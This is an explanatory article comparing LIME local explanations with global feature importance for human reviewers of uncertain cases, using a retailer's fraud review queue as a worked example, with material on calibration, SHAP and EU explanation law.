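# LIME explanations versus global feature importance in human review of edge cases

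## What is an edge case, and what can a reviewer be told about it?

Many organisations use a machine-learning model to score each case, decide the clear ones automatically, and send the rest to a human reviewer. Online retailers and financial firms check payments for fraud this way. An *edge case* is a case the model is unsure about, or one unlike most of its training data.

A reviewer of an edge case may want to know why the model scored it as it did, and software can offer two kinds of answer. A *global attribution* lists the features that most affect the model's scores overall, usually on average over many cases. A feature is a single input, such as the price of an order or the age of an account. A *local explanation* covers only the case under review. The best-known way to produce one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced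 in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one case.

### A review queue, step by step

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, describe the fraud checks of a large online retailer in unusual detail. They keep the company's name private but give its cut-offs. An order passes through the queue like this:

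1. A model scores the order for its risk of fraud, from 0 to 1000. The model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, each one a branching series of questions about the order.
2. If the score is under 500, the system approves the order automatically. This happens to 82.1% of transactions.
3. If the score is above 617, the system rejects the order automatically. This happens to 3.2%.
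4. Any score in between sends the order to a fraud analyst. This range is the *review band*, and by subtraction it takes in about one transaction in seven.

The retailer's rules also flag some orders with scores outside the band. These make up 6.2% of the transactions in the researchers' dataset, which covers eight weeks in autumn 2019.

The analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device type, and the history of the card or account. Approving the order brings in revenue but may let a fraud through, while rejecting it may turn away an honest customer, who could take later purchases elsewhere. The analyst can also escalate the order to a senior colleague, who investigates further and may contact the customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues put the time this takes at ten minutes.

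Scores in the band are easy to misread as probabilities. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same retailer, points out that users may take a score near either end of the scale as a sign that the model is confident, and a score near the middle as a sign of doubt. That is a fair reading of the model, but an order scoring 560 does not have a 56% chance of being fraudulent, because only about 15% of the orders that analysts review are frauds. An analyst who rejected everything in the band would turn away more than five honest customers for each fraud stopped.

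### Ambiguous cases and novel cases

A model with a *reject option* can decline to decide a case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea back to 1970 and gives ambiguity and novelty as the two reasons for handing a case over.

An ambiguous case usually lies close to the *decision boundary*, the set of inputs at which the model's decision switches. Outcomes often overlap there. Suppose two orders match on every feature the retailer records, but one comes from a thief and the other is a parent's present to a student in another city. More training data will not separate them, because the recorded features don't include the fact that distinguishes them. Ambiguity can also come from a model of the wrong shape, such as a straight line where the true division between fraud and honest trade is a curve.

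Where outcomes overlap, the training data contain both frauds and honest orders, so a well-fitted model gives a middling score. "Unsure" means no more than that. The standard test, which appears in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), takes the probability of the likeliest outcome and rejects the case if that probability falls below a threshold *t*. With only two outcomes, and *p* as the probability of fraud, a person gets the case whenever

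1 − *t* < *p* < *t*.

A threshold of 0.6 sends everything between 0.4 and 0.6 to a reviewer, and a higher threshold widens the range. The retailer's review band works the same way, but uses two separate cut-offs instead of one symmetrical threshold.

A novel case is unlike anything in the training data. The training set may never have covered the situation, customers' habits may have changed since the data was collected, a sensor may have broken, or somebody may have built the input to mislead the model. The score for such a case can look certain even though almost no training data supports it.

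Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, explain how this comes about in random forests, the retailer's kind of model. Each tree cuts the space of possible inputs into boxes. For a box *r*, it counts the training cases inside, *N<sub>r</sub>*, and those among them with outcome *k*, *N<sub>rk</sub>*. Every later case that lands in the box gets the same probability for that outcome:

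*P*(outcome *k*) = *N<sub>rk</sub>* / *N<sub>r</sub>*.

A decision tree's boxes at the edge of the training data are open-ended. For example, one box might take all orders above $2,000. If the training data had 200 such orders, none above $5,000, and two were frauds, the tree would give an order for $90,000 the same 1% risk as the others. Combining many trees does not remove the problem, because each tree has its own open-ended boxes.

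Neural networks have a similar fault for a different reason. A network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero, also divides the input space into regions. Within each region, its raw output is a linear function of the input. The outermost regions are unbounded, so the raw output can keep growing as a case moves away from the training data, and a large raw output converts into a probability close to 0 or 1.

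A model can have this fault and still look excellent on ordinary data. Statisticians call a model *calibrated* if its probabilities match the frequencies: among orders to which it gives a 30% risk, about 30% turn out to be frauds. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, note that calibration measures taken over a whole test set hardly register the outliers in it. They also show why calibration and caution pull apart where data are scarce. Suppose a region holds *N* known cases, *s* of them frauds. The unbiased estimate of the risk is *s*/*N*, which jumps to 100% after a single fraud. A more cautious estimate adds α imaginary cases of each outcome:

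(*s* + α) / (*N* + 2α).

With α = 1, one fraud gives an estimated risk of two-thirds, and no data gives one-half. This biases estimates towards one-half, but the bias stops mattering once data are plentiful. On three synthetic datasets, Grefsrud and colleagues found that none of four deep-learning methods built to report uncertainty did so consistently for cases far from the training data, though all four were reasonably calibrated on ordinary test cases. They warn against generalising beyond those datasets.

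A review band therefore catches ambiguous cases but misses many novel ones. Some novel cases will get a middling score and reach an analyst, but the $90,000 order would go straight through. A separate check that compares each order with the training data could catch it. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that such a check can run before the model and without any knowledge of it, whereas a check for ambiguity needs the model's output. The retailer's extra rules also work outside the score, so they could stop the $90,000 order if someone had written a rule that covered it.

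### What can appear on the reviewer's screen

In an invented example, a customer buys a camera lens for $420. The account is six years old, but the billing email address is new, and the parcel is going to a city 1,100 km from the billing address. The same card paid for another order nine minutes earlier. These facts are the raw data. The model gives the order a score of 560, which falls in the band.

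Besides the data and the score, the retailer's software can show a *feature attribution*, a list of features with a number for each one's influence on the model's output. The table compares a local explanation of the lens order with a global attribution for the same imaginary model. The local figures are in points of score, and a plus sign means the feature pushed the score towards fraud. The global figures are the average size of each feature's influence over all orders, so they have no sign.

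| Feature | Raw data for this order | Local explanation | Global attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the card's last order | 9 minutes | +85 | 8 |
| Age of account | 6 years | −70 | 75 |
| Distance between billing and shipping addresses | 1,100 km | +60 | 45 |
| Age of billing email address | 4 days | +40 | 30 |
| Location of internet connection | Same city as delivery | −25 | 20 |
| Order value | $420 | +5 | 90 |

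The local column draws the analyst's attention to the nine minutes since the card's last order. The analyst can look up that order, and if it was for a camera body going to the same address, the short gap looks innocent. The global column, which is the same for every order in the queue, puts order value first and the time since the last order at the bottom, perhaps because few customers order twice within an hour.

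During the experiments, the retailer's analysts saw something close to the local column. Of the 111 features available to the explanation methods, the display listed the six with the largest influence in either direction. It used red for features that pushed towards fraud and green for those that pushed away from it. Jesus and colleagues also had the software turn feature names into plain descriptions and convert raw values, for example from seconds to days.

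There are several ways to compute a global attribution. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the example of permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error grows when one feature's values are shuffled among the cases. Molnar recommends local methods to developers who are debugging a model and want to understand edge cases, but developers have different aims from an analyst with a queue to clear, and more time.

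Only the raw data describe the customer, since the score and both attributions describe the model. The +85 means that this model raises its score when orders follow each other quickly. It does not establish whether thieves behave that way, and the analyst may know more about that than the model's training data could show.

### Fidelity and stability

LIME's simple model is a *local surrogate*, which means it imitates the complex model around one case. It must be a good approximation near that case, but it "does not have to be a good global approximation", as Molnar writes in the chapter *LIME*. *Fidelity* measures how closely the surrogate reproduces the complex model's outputs in a stated neighbourhood of the case.

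Suppose the lens order had come three days after the previous order on the card. If the fraud model would then score it 480 and the surrogate gives 484, the surrogate is faithful, at least for that change. If the surrogate gives 540, the explanation the analyst sees misdescribes the fraud model. Fidelity measures only agreement with the model, so an explanation can be perfectly faithful even when the model's score is wrong.

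*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when the software recomputes it or when the input barely changes. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) treats stability as agreement between repeated runs on the same input, which matters for LIME because it draws its altered copies of the case at random. Jesus and colleagues use the term to mean that similar inputs get similar explanations. An analyst might see the nine-minute gap ranked first when the page loads and fourth when it reloads, or see it drop down the list because the lens cost $421 instead of $420.

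High stability is no evidence of fidelity. A program that printed the same six features for every order would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing about any individual order.

### Trusting a prediction, trusting a model

Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME around the distinction between trusting a *prediction*, which means being willing to act on it, and trusting a *model*, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use.

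Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate trust in a single prediction with a doctor whose software predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor uses medical knowledge to accept or reject that reasoning for this patient. Trust in the model as a whole more often concerns whoever decides whether to deploy it. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model that relies on this correlation does well on test data but fails in the clinic, and an explanation with "patient ID" near the top would expose the problem. To help people judge a whole model, they proposed showing a varied selection of explained predictions, because a single one gives little information about the model's overall behaviour.

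A fraud analyst must judge a model's prediction about an order for a lens. Someone else has already chosen the model. Its good record across all orders is weak evidence that it is right about this one, because most of those orders are easy.

An analyst's attitude to the model also may not match how they use its output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record. People sometimes rely on a system they do not much trust because their job requires it. Over-reliance is accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Someone who follows every recommendation of an accurate system will get good results on average, but Raees and Papangelis do not count this as appropriate reliance because the person is not distinguishing good advice from bad.

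Passi and Vorvoreanu observe in *Overreliance on AI* (2022) that calls for human oversight make users the last line of defence against a system's failures, and over-reliance removes that defence. The EU's AI Act addresses the same risk in *Article 14* (European Commission), which requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of "automation bias", interpret the output correctly and override it where necessary.

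In the review band the model gives a score but no verdict, so over-reliance there means making a wrong decision because the score or its explanation pointed toward it. For example, an analyst over-relies on the explanation if they see a red bar beside "9 minutes since last order" and reject an honest customer's lens order without opening the card's history.

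## How does LIME explain a single decision?

LIME explains a decision by making altered copies of the case, often thousands, and recording the model's output for each one. It then fits a simple formula to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients appear as bars on the reviewer's screen. LIME has "model-agnostic" in its name because it needs no access to the model's internals and works with any model that turns an input into a score.

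### The steps

Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method for any case *x*, which could be the lens order:

1. LIME describes the case as a list of parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a message or a fact like "billing email address less than a week old". This list is the *interpretable representation*, and it need not match the model's own inputs. A part gets a 1 if it is as in the original and a 0 if it is missing or different, so the case itself is a row of ones.
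2. LIME makes *perturbed samples*, which are altered copies of the case. It turns some of the ones into zeros at random, which gives a new row *z′*, and builds a matching input *z* that the model can read.
3. The model scores every copy. The score of a copy is *f*(*z*).
4. Each copy gets a weight that depends on its distance *D* from the case: π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²). The *kernel width* σ fixes how fast the weight falls. A copy at distance zero weighs 1, a copy at distance σ weighs 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance weighs 0.02.
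5. LIME chooses the *K* parts that will appear in the explanation.
6. LIME fits a linear formula to those *K* parts by weighted least squares, so an error on a nearby copy costs more than the same error on a distant one.

### The objective

Behind these steps is a single optimisation problem:

ξ(*x*) = argmin<sub>*g* ∈ *G*</sub> [ *L*(*f*, *g*, π<sub>*x*</sub>) + Ω(*g*) ]

- *f* is the model, and *g* is a candidate surrogate from a family *G* of simple models. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear formulas but also allow for others, such as short decision trees.
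- π<sub>*x*</sub> is the weighting from step 4, which defines what counts as near the case.
- *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* in that neighbourhood. For linear surrogates it is the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))², over all the copies.
- Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. In the linear version it is zero if *g* uses at most *K* parts and infinite if it uses more, which makes *K* a hard limit.
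- "argmin" means the *g* that makes the total smallest, and that *g* is the explanation, ξ(*x*).

Solving this exactly would mean trying every possible set of *K* parts, or about 2.3 billion sets for the retailer's 111 features and six bars. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They use it only to select the *K* parts and then refit the coefficients.

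The public LIME library chooses features differently, according to a copy of its source code on uithub. For explanations of up to six features, it adds features one at a time, each time picking the one that most improves the fit. For longer explanations, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. The final fit is a ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients slightly towards zero, though with thousands of copies the shrinkage is usually negligible.

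### A worked example with two warning signs

Suppose a fraud model looks at only two warning signs: the buyer is using a new device (*a*), and the shipping address does not match the billing address (*b*). The order under review has both and scores 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. With two signs there are only four possible copies, so a table can show the whole calculation. The last column holds the result of the fit.

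| New device (*a*) | Address mismatch (*b*) | Model's score | Weight | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.2 | −0.06 |

The weights are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. (Under the exponential formula, a weight of 0.6 for one change would imply 0.36 for two.) The surrogate has the form *g* = *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w<sub>a</sub>a* + *w<sub>b</sub>b*, and the fit looks for the three numbers that minimise

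1(0.55 − *w*<sub>0</sub> − *w<sub>a</sub>* − *w<sub>b</sub>*)² + 0.6(0.20 − *w*<sub>0</sub> − *w<sub>a</sub>*)² + 0.6(0.15 − *w*<sub>0</sub> − *w<sub>b</sub>*)² + 0.2(0.10 − *w*<sub>0</sub>)².

Setting the three derivatives to zero gives three equations:

- 2.4*w*<sub>0</sub> + 1.6*w<sub>a</sub>* + 1.6*w<sub>b</sub>* = 0.78
- 1.6*w*<sub>0</sub> + 1.6*w<sub>a</sub>* + 1.0*w<sub>b</sub>* = 0.67
- 1.6*w*<sub>0</sub> + 1.0*w<sub>a</sub>* + 1.6*w<sub>b</sub>* = 0.64

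The fitted surrogate has an intercept of −0.06 and coefficients of 0.31 for the new device and 0.26 for the address mismatch. It reproduces about 89% of the weighted variation in the model's scores (its weighted *R*²).

A new device alone raises the model's score from 0.10 to 0.20, and an address mismatch alone raises it to 0.15. If the effects added up, the two together would give 0.25. The actual score is 0.55, so 0.30 of it comes from the combination. A linear surrogate has no term for combinations, so the fit spreads most of that 0.30 over the bars for the two signs. The analyst would see two red bars of similar length and would probably conclude, wrongly, that each sign is suspicious in its own right.

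A very different model could produce the same bars, so the analyst cannot tell from them which model is in use. Suppose a second model scores an order at 0.09 with neither sign, 0.40 with a new device, 0.35 with an address mismatch and 0.66 with both. LIME would again give 0.31 for the new device and 0.26 for the mismatch. If the analyst learns that the customer has just replaced a broken phone and discounts the new device, the mismatch alone would still give a score of 0.35 under the second model, but only 0.15 under the first.

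The *R*² of 0.89 is unlikely to alarm anyone either. But the documentation of ELI5, another explanation library, warns that a high score for the surrogate may only mean that the model was too easy to imitate on the generated copies, or that the weights restricted the surrogate to an area around the case too small to be interesting.

One fix would be to add a third part, "new device and address mismatch together". The surrogate would then match all four scores exactly, with a weight of 0.30 on the combination. But 111 features make 6,105 pairs, and someone would have to choose which to include.

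The effects of changing different features often add up. A tutorial for the LIME library, on nbviewer, explains a random forest that identifies iris species from flower measurements. For one flower, the forest gives setosa a probability of 1.00. Increasing the petal width cuts this to 0.48, increasing the petal length cuts it to 0.55, and increasing both cuts it to 0.03. The separate drops, 0.52 and 0.45, add up to the joint drop of 0.97, so two bars, one for each feature, describe these changes well.

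The weights also affect the bars. If all four copies in the fraud example had equal weight, the coefficients would be 0.25 and 0.20. If the copy with neither sign had zero weight, they would be 0.40 and 0.35. The model and the order of the bars are the same in both cases.

### Text and images

For text, LIME treats each distinct word as a part. It deletes a random selection of words, and by default it removes every occurrence of a deleted word. It might turn "I hate this movie" into "I hate movie" and "I this movie". If the model's output changes sharply whenever "hate" is missing, LIME gives "hate" a large coefficient. The explanation consists of words even if the model converts them into long strings of numbers that mean nothing to a person.

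O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* describes a random forest that separates online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 92.4% accuracy on test messages. LIME's explanation of one correct answer gave weight to "Posting", a word from the message header. That word appears in 21.6% of the training messages but in only two of those about Christianity, so the forest had learned a quirk of the dataset. An analyst reviewing a borderline message could see from such an explanation that the forest was relying on a word unrelated to the message's topic.

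A single pixel means little to a person, so for images LIME first divides the picture into *superpixels*, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then hides random patches and records how the model's output changes. In a second example from O'Reilly, a neural network identifies a picture as a tree frog, with "pool table" as a less likely answer. The patches with the highest weights for "tree frog" cover the frog's face. Those for "pool table" include its eyes and hands, which look a little like billiard balls on a green background.

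The choice of parts limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so no set of patches can explain the answer.

### Tables of data

A fraud model usually works on a table, with one row per order and one column per feature. LIME can delete a word from a message, but it cannot leave an order's account age blank, so it has to substitute another value. The tabular version of LIME takes these values from the training data, so unlike the text and image versions, it needs a training set or at least summary statistics from one.

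By default, the software divides each continuous feature into quartiles, four ranges that each hold about a quarter of the training cases. To make a copy, it draws a range for each continuous feature according to how common that range is in the training data, then draws a value within that range. For a categorical feature, such as browser type, it draws a category according to how common that category is in the training data. It then records a 1 for each feature whose range or category matches the original's and a 0 for each feature that doesn't match.

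So LIME draws the copies from the spread of the whole training set, not from around the case, and only the weights make the explanation local. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, also point out that the software draws each feature independently, even when two features are strongly correlated in the training data. A copy of the lens order might therefore combine a week-old account with five years of purchases. Such copies may distort the explanation and reduce its fidelity.

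The quartiles also make each bar refer to a range instead of an exact value. In the lens order, nine minutes had passed since the card's last order. If a quarter of all orders come within four days of the previous one, the default explanation would have a bar for "time since last order: 4 days or less", which would average the model's response to nine minutes with its responses to the rest of that range. This version of LIME therefore couldn't produce the +85 bar for "9 minutes" in the earlier table.

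Users can choose ten ranges instead of four, or ranges that a small decision tree picks using the outcomes in the training data. If they turn ranges off, according to the LIME documentation, the software draws continuous values from a bell curve centred on the training average, unless the user sets an option that centres it on the case. In the code, this option has no effect while ranges are in use, so a user who turns it on but keeps the other defaults still gets copies from the whole training set.

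Other packages make different choices. Garreau and von Luxburg mention that localModel works out separate ranges for each case, while iml uses no ranges. Two programs that both offer "LIME" may therefore give different explanations for the same order.

### The default settings

The library's defaults differ between text, images and tables. Here *d* is the number of columns in the training data. The last two rows follow from the formulas in the code.

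| Setting | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a 0 | Word deleted | Patch filled with its average colour | Value from another range or category |
| Perturbed samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Most features in an explanation | 10 | In effect, every patch | 10 |
| Distance | Cosine distance × 100 | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √*d* |
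| Weight of a copy with half its parts changed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Weight of a copy with every part changed | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.41 |

Cosine distance measures the angle between two rows of numbers. It equals 1 − √*s* for a copy that keeps a share *s* of the original's parts. The text version multiplies this distance by 100, so its width of 25 is equivalent to the image version's width of 0.25.

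For tables with the default ranges, the squared distance is the number of features that changed. The default width grows with the number of columns, so a copy's weight depends on the share of its features that changed. Whether the table has ten columns or 111, a copy that differs from the case in every feature keeps 41% of the weight of an identical copy. With quartiles, a typical copy differs in three-quarters of its continuous features and keeps about 51%, so the neighbourhood is only loosely local.

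Anyone who copies a width from a paper into the software should check the formula first. Ribeiro and colleagues define the weight as exp(−*D*²/σ²), but the library uses the square root of that, exp(−*D*²/2σ²). A width in the library therefore corresponds to a width about 1.4 times as large in the original formula. Garreau and von Luxburg use the library's formula but give the default width as √(0.75*d*). The official documentation and a copy of the tabular code on Hugging Face both give it as 0.75 × √*d*. For 111 columns, the default is 7.9 according to the documentation and code, but 9.1 according to Garreau and von Luxburg's expression.

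Some software reduces a copy's weight much more sharply with distance. The function *gaussian_kernel*, in the statistical language R, uses the original formula with σ = 1. This gives a copy with two changed features a weight of 0.14, and one with ten changed features a weight of less than 0.0001.

### How to read a coefficient

A coefficient compares the copies that share a part with the case and the copies that don't. Garreau and von Luxburg proved what the coefficients of the tabular version settle on as the number of copies grows, provided the software does not select features first. The result is simplest if the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally. With *p* ranges per feature, the coefficient of feature *j* is

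β<sub>*j*</sub> = *p*/(*p* − 1) × ( E[*f* | feature *j* is in the case's range] − E[*f*] ),

where E stands for an average over the copies. This is the same as the model's average score for copies inside the case's range minus its average score for copies outside it. In the fraud example with equal weights, the two copies with a new device average 0.375 and the two without one average 0.125, which gives the coefficient of 0.25 from before. With a narrower kernel, both averages become weighted averages.

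The proof implies that if the model ignores a feature, LIME's coefficient for that feature is zero apart from random noise. It also implies that if the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own.

A tutorial example on nbviewer compares a LIME coefficient with a direct test. A random forest gives a foul-smelling mushroom a 1.00 probability of being poisonous, and LIME's coefficient for the foul odour is about 0.25. Replacing the foul odour with each of the eight others, and weighting the results by how common each odour is, gives an average probability of 0.77. The drop of 0.23 is close to the coefficient, but the size of the drop depends on the replacement odour. The probability falls to 0.70 with no odour and stays between 0.86 and 0.89 with the other seven. An analyst interested in one particular alternative would do better to run the model on it.

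Coefficients also allow rough predictions of how the model's output will change when a feature is removed. In a blog post that accompanies the source code on uithub, a message has a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12 towards that answer. Deleting both words should lower the probability to about 0.31. The same subtraction fails in the two-sign fraud example, where removing the address mismatch should give a score of 0.55 − 0.26 = 0.29, but the model gives 0.20. Software could run this check for the largest bar on an analyst's screen with one extra query.

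The coefficients and the intercept add up to the surrogate's score of 0.52, which differs from the model's score of 0.55. The new device's coefficient of 0.31 is therefore not a share of the model's score. The two bars alone add up to 0.57, more than the whole score, because the library's chart leaves out the intercept of −0.06.

Like the +85 in the lens order, the 0.31 coefficient for a new device describes only the model and is not a cause. It also does not predict how the score would change if the customer acted differently, because LIME changes features independently of each other, while one action can change several together. Having the lens sent home, for example, would change the distance between the addresses and perhaps also whether the internet connection is in the same city as the delivery.

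### What an explanation costs

LIME spends most of its computing time querying the model, once for each copy. Ribeiro and colleagues note that this time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model, not on the size of the dataset. In 2016, explaining a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 copies took them under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of Inception, a large neural network for images, took about ten minutes. Faster hardware shortens these times but doesn't change the number of queries.

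Out of 10,000 of the retailer's orders, about 1,470 have scores in the review band. Scoring all 10,000 takes 10,000 queries, while explaining the 1,470 at the default setting takes 7.35 million. At three seconds per explanation, this would take about 74 minutes on one laptop, which is manageable if the software prepares the explanations while orders wait in the queue. That many queries would be expensive if each one carried a fee, and slow if each took a second.

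LIME runs faster with fewer copies, but its explanations then vary more at random from one run to the next. Captum, another explanation library, makes only 50 copies by default, compared with the LIME library's 5,000 for text and tables.

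## Why explain the single case rather than the whole model?

The main argument for local explanations is that a global attribution averages over many cases, which can hide what makes one case unusual.

### How to compute a global attribution

To compute *permutation importance*, the software takes cases with known outcomes and records the model's error, *e*. It then shuffles the column for one feature, *j*, so that each order keeps its other features but gets, for example, another order's account age. It runs the model on the cases again and records the new error, *e<sub>j</sub>*. The importance of feature *j* is *e<sub>j</sub>* − *e*, which is zero if the model ignores that feature.

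The *mean absolute SHAP value* is calculated without using outcomes. SHAP methods divide a prediction among the features using Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for sharing a joint gain. The calculation starts from a baseline score and adds the case's actual features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the score. The change depends on the order in which features are added, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all orders.

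In the earlier example with two warning signs, the baseline is the score of 0.10 for an order with neither sign. A new device adds 0.10 if it is counted first and 0.40 if it is counted after the address mismatch, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The mismatch adds 0.05 or 0.35, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values sum to 0.45, the difference between the baseline and the order's score of 0.55.

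To get a global attribution, the software computes the Shapley value φ<sub>*ij*</sub> of feature *j* in each case *i*, drops the signs and averages over all *n* cases:

importance of *j* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |φ<sub>*ij*</sub>|

Dropping the signs of a feature's effects keeps increases and decreases in the score from cancelling out, but it also hides their direction. For example, account age can rank high because old accounts lower the score and new ones raise it, but an analyst cannot tell from the ranking whether it raised or lowered the score of the order under review.

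### What the average hides

Suppose a fraud model that scores orders from 0 to 1 adds 0.40 whenever the parcel is going to a forwarding company. Of 1,000 orders, 20 have such an address, and the feature contributes nothing to the rest. Its global importance is

(20 × 0.40 + 980 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.008.

Yet this feature determines what happens to those 20 orders. With a review band that starts at 0.50, an order that would otherwise score 0.15 and go straight through now scores 0.55 and goes to an analyst. A feature that moves every score up or down by 0.02 has a global importance of 0.020, two and a half times that of the first feature, but it can only change the outcome for orders already within 0.02 of a cut-off.

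The figure of 0.008 assumes a baseline order without a forwarding address. SHAP software often uses the average order as the baseline instead. The address would then get 0.392 in each of the 20 orders and −0.008 in each of the others. Its mean absolute value would be 0.016, which is twice as much but still less than the nudge.

Permutation importance can also miss a feature that affects few orders. Shuffling the address feature would change only about 39 of the 1,000 scores, because about 20 orders would lose a forwarding address and about 20 others would gain one. The other scores would stay the same, so the average error can't rise much. And because the measure counts only errors, a feature that leads to as many wrong decisions as right ones can have an importance near zero.

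Averaging over only the orders in the review band hides less. At the retailer's rates, about 147 of 1,000 orders fall in the band. If they include all 20 forwarding orders, the feature's importance within the band is 20 × 0.40 / 147, or 0.054. The feature may then rank higher, but that ranking would be misleading for the other 127 orders.

Ribeiro and colleagues write that features important to the model overall may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. They add that an explanation faithful to the whole model would also be faithful in each case, but for complex models it remains difficult to find one that people can understand.

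### What the reviewer is supposed to gain

A local explanation is useful to a reviewer who has information the model lacks, as the doctor does in the flu example. For the lens order, the analyst can find the camera body purchase in the card's history. If the model has no feature for "accessory to the previous purchase", the analyst has good reason to discount the 85 points that the short gap added to the score of 560. That leaves 475, below the cut-off of 500 for automatic approval. This figure is rough because the short gap may also affect the score in combination with other features. The global attribution would have given the analyst no reason to check the card's history first.

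Ribeiro and colleagues tested this procedure on simulated reviewers. They labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed the model's answer. Each simulated reviewer saw only the explanation, subtracted the bars for untrustworthy features, and rejected the prediction if the surrogate's answer changed. On book and DVD reviews, with four kinds of model, LIME led to better judgements than three other ways of choosing the features to show. But these reviewers knew which features to distrust and subtracted without mistakes, whereas a fraud analyst has to work out which reasons are bad by examining each card history.

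An analyst who has no information beyond the model's inputs gains much less from the explanation. The score of 560 already reflects the four-day-old email address. If the analyst notices the address in the raw data, then sees the score, then sees a red bar for it in the LIME explanation, they may treat one fact as three pieces of evidence.

The type of edge case also matters. In an ambiguous case, the bars often support both outcomes, which can suggest what to check but not which outcome is right. In a novel case, such as the $90,000 order, the bars would attribute the low score to particular features without showing that the model had never seen a comparable order.

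Experienced reviewers may also have less use for local explanations than this argument assumes. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) report in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that almost all the studies they reviewed included a local explanation, because users need one to decide whether to accept a recommendation. But they also report that people with more domain knowledge rely on local explanations less, since they can decide from the raw data, and care more about how the model works overall. They cite only one study for this, and they describe other work in which adding global feature importance had no effect on users. Still, fraud analysts are the kind of domain experts they describe.

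### The newsgroup classifier

The best-known text example in the LIME paper is a support vector machine classifier trained to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out test messages correctly, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The random forest described earlier also relied on "Posting". Removing the message headers does not fix the problem, because the classifier then relies on the names of frequent posters.

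To see how much this mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier classified 57.3% of them correctly, while guessing would get about half right. The researchers also trained a second version after removing many of the unhelpful features by hand.

| | Newsgroup test messages | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

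Anyone choosing by newsgroup accuracy would have picked the worse model.

The example is a weaker argument for local over global explanations than it seems, because "Posting" occurs in more than a fifth of the training messages and a global attribution would probably have ranked it highly. The example does show that an accuracy figure is not enough. But the fault is in the whole model, so a reviewer who overrides one prediction leaves it in place for the next message.

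### What the law requires

Several laws entitle people to reasons for a decision in their own case, which gives organisations another motive to produce local explanations.

Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted that phrase in 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also disclosed a score that showed very good credit standing, even though its assessment had led to the refusal.

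The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, according to the judgment on the legal database BAILII. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. For credit profiling, a national court could accept an explanation of to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

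"Equal weighting" is in effect a global attribution, and an Austrian court had already found that it did not let the customer understand how her score came about. LIME's averaged coefficients don't quite match the Court's suggestion either, because it concerns particular changes to one person's data, which the company could test by rerunning the model.

This right covers decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. At the retailer, it would cover the 3.2% of orders that the system rejects automatically, if losing an order is significant enough to count. Cases that a person reviews can also be covered, since the Court held in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when another firm draws strongly on it. But the duty to explain applies mainly to cases that no reviewer sees, and the organisation owes the explanation to the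 customer.

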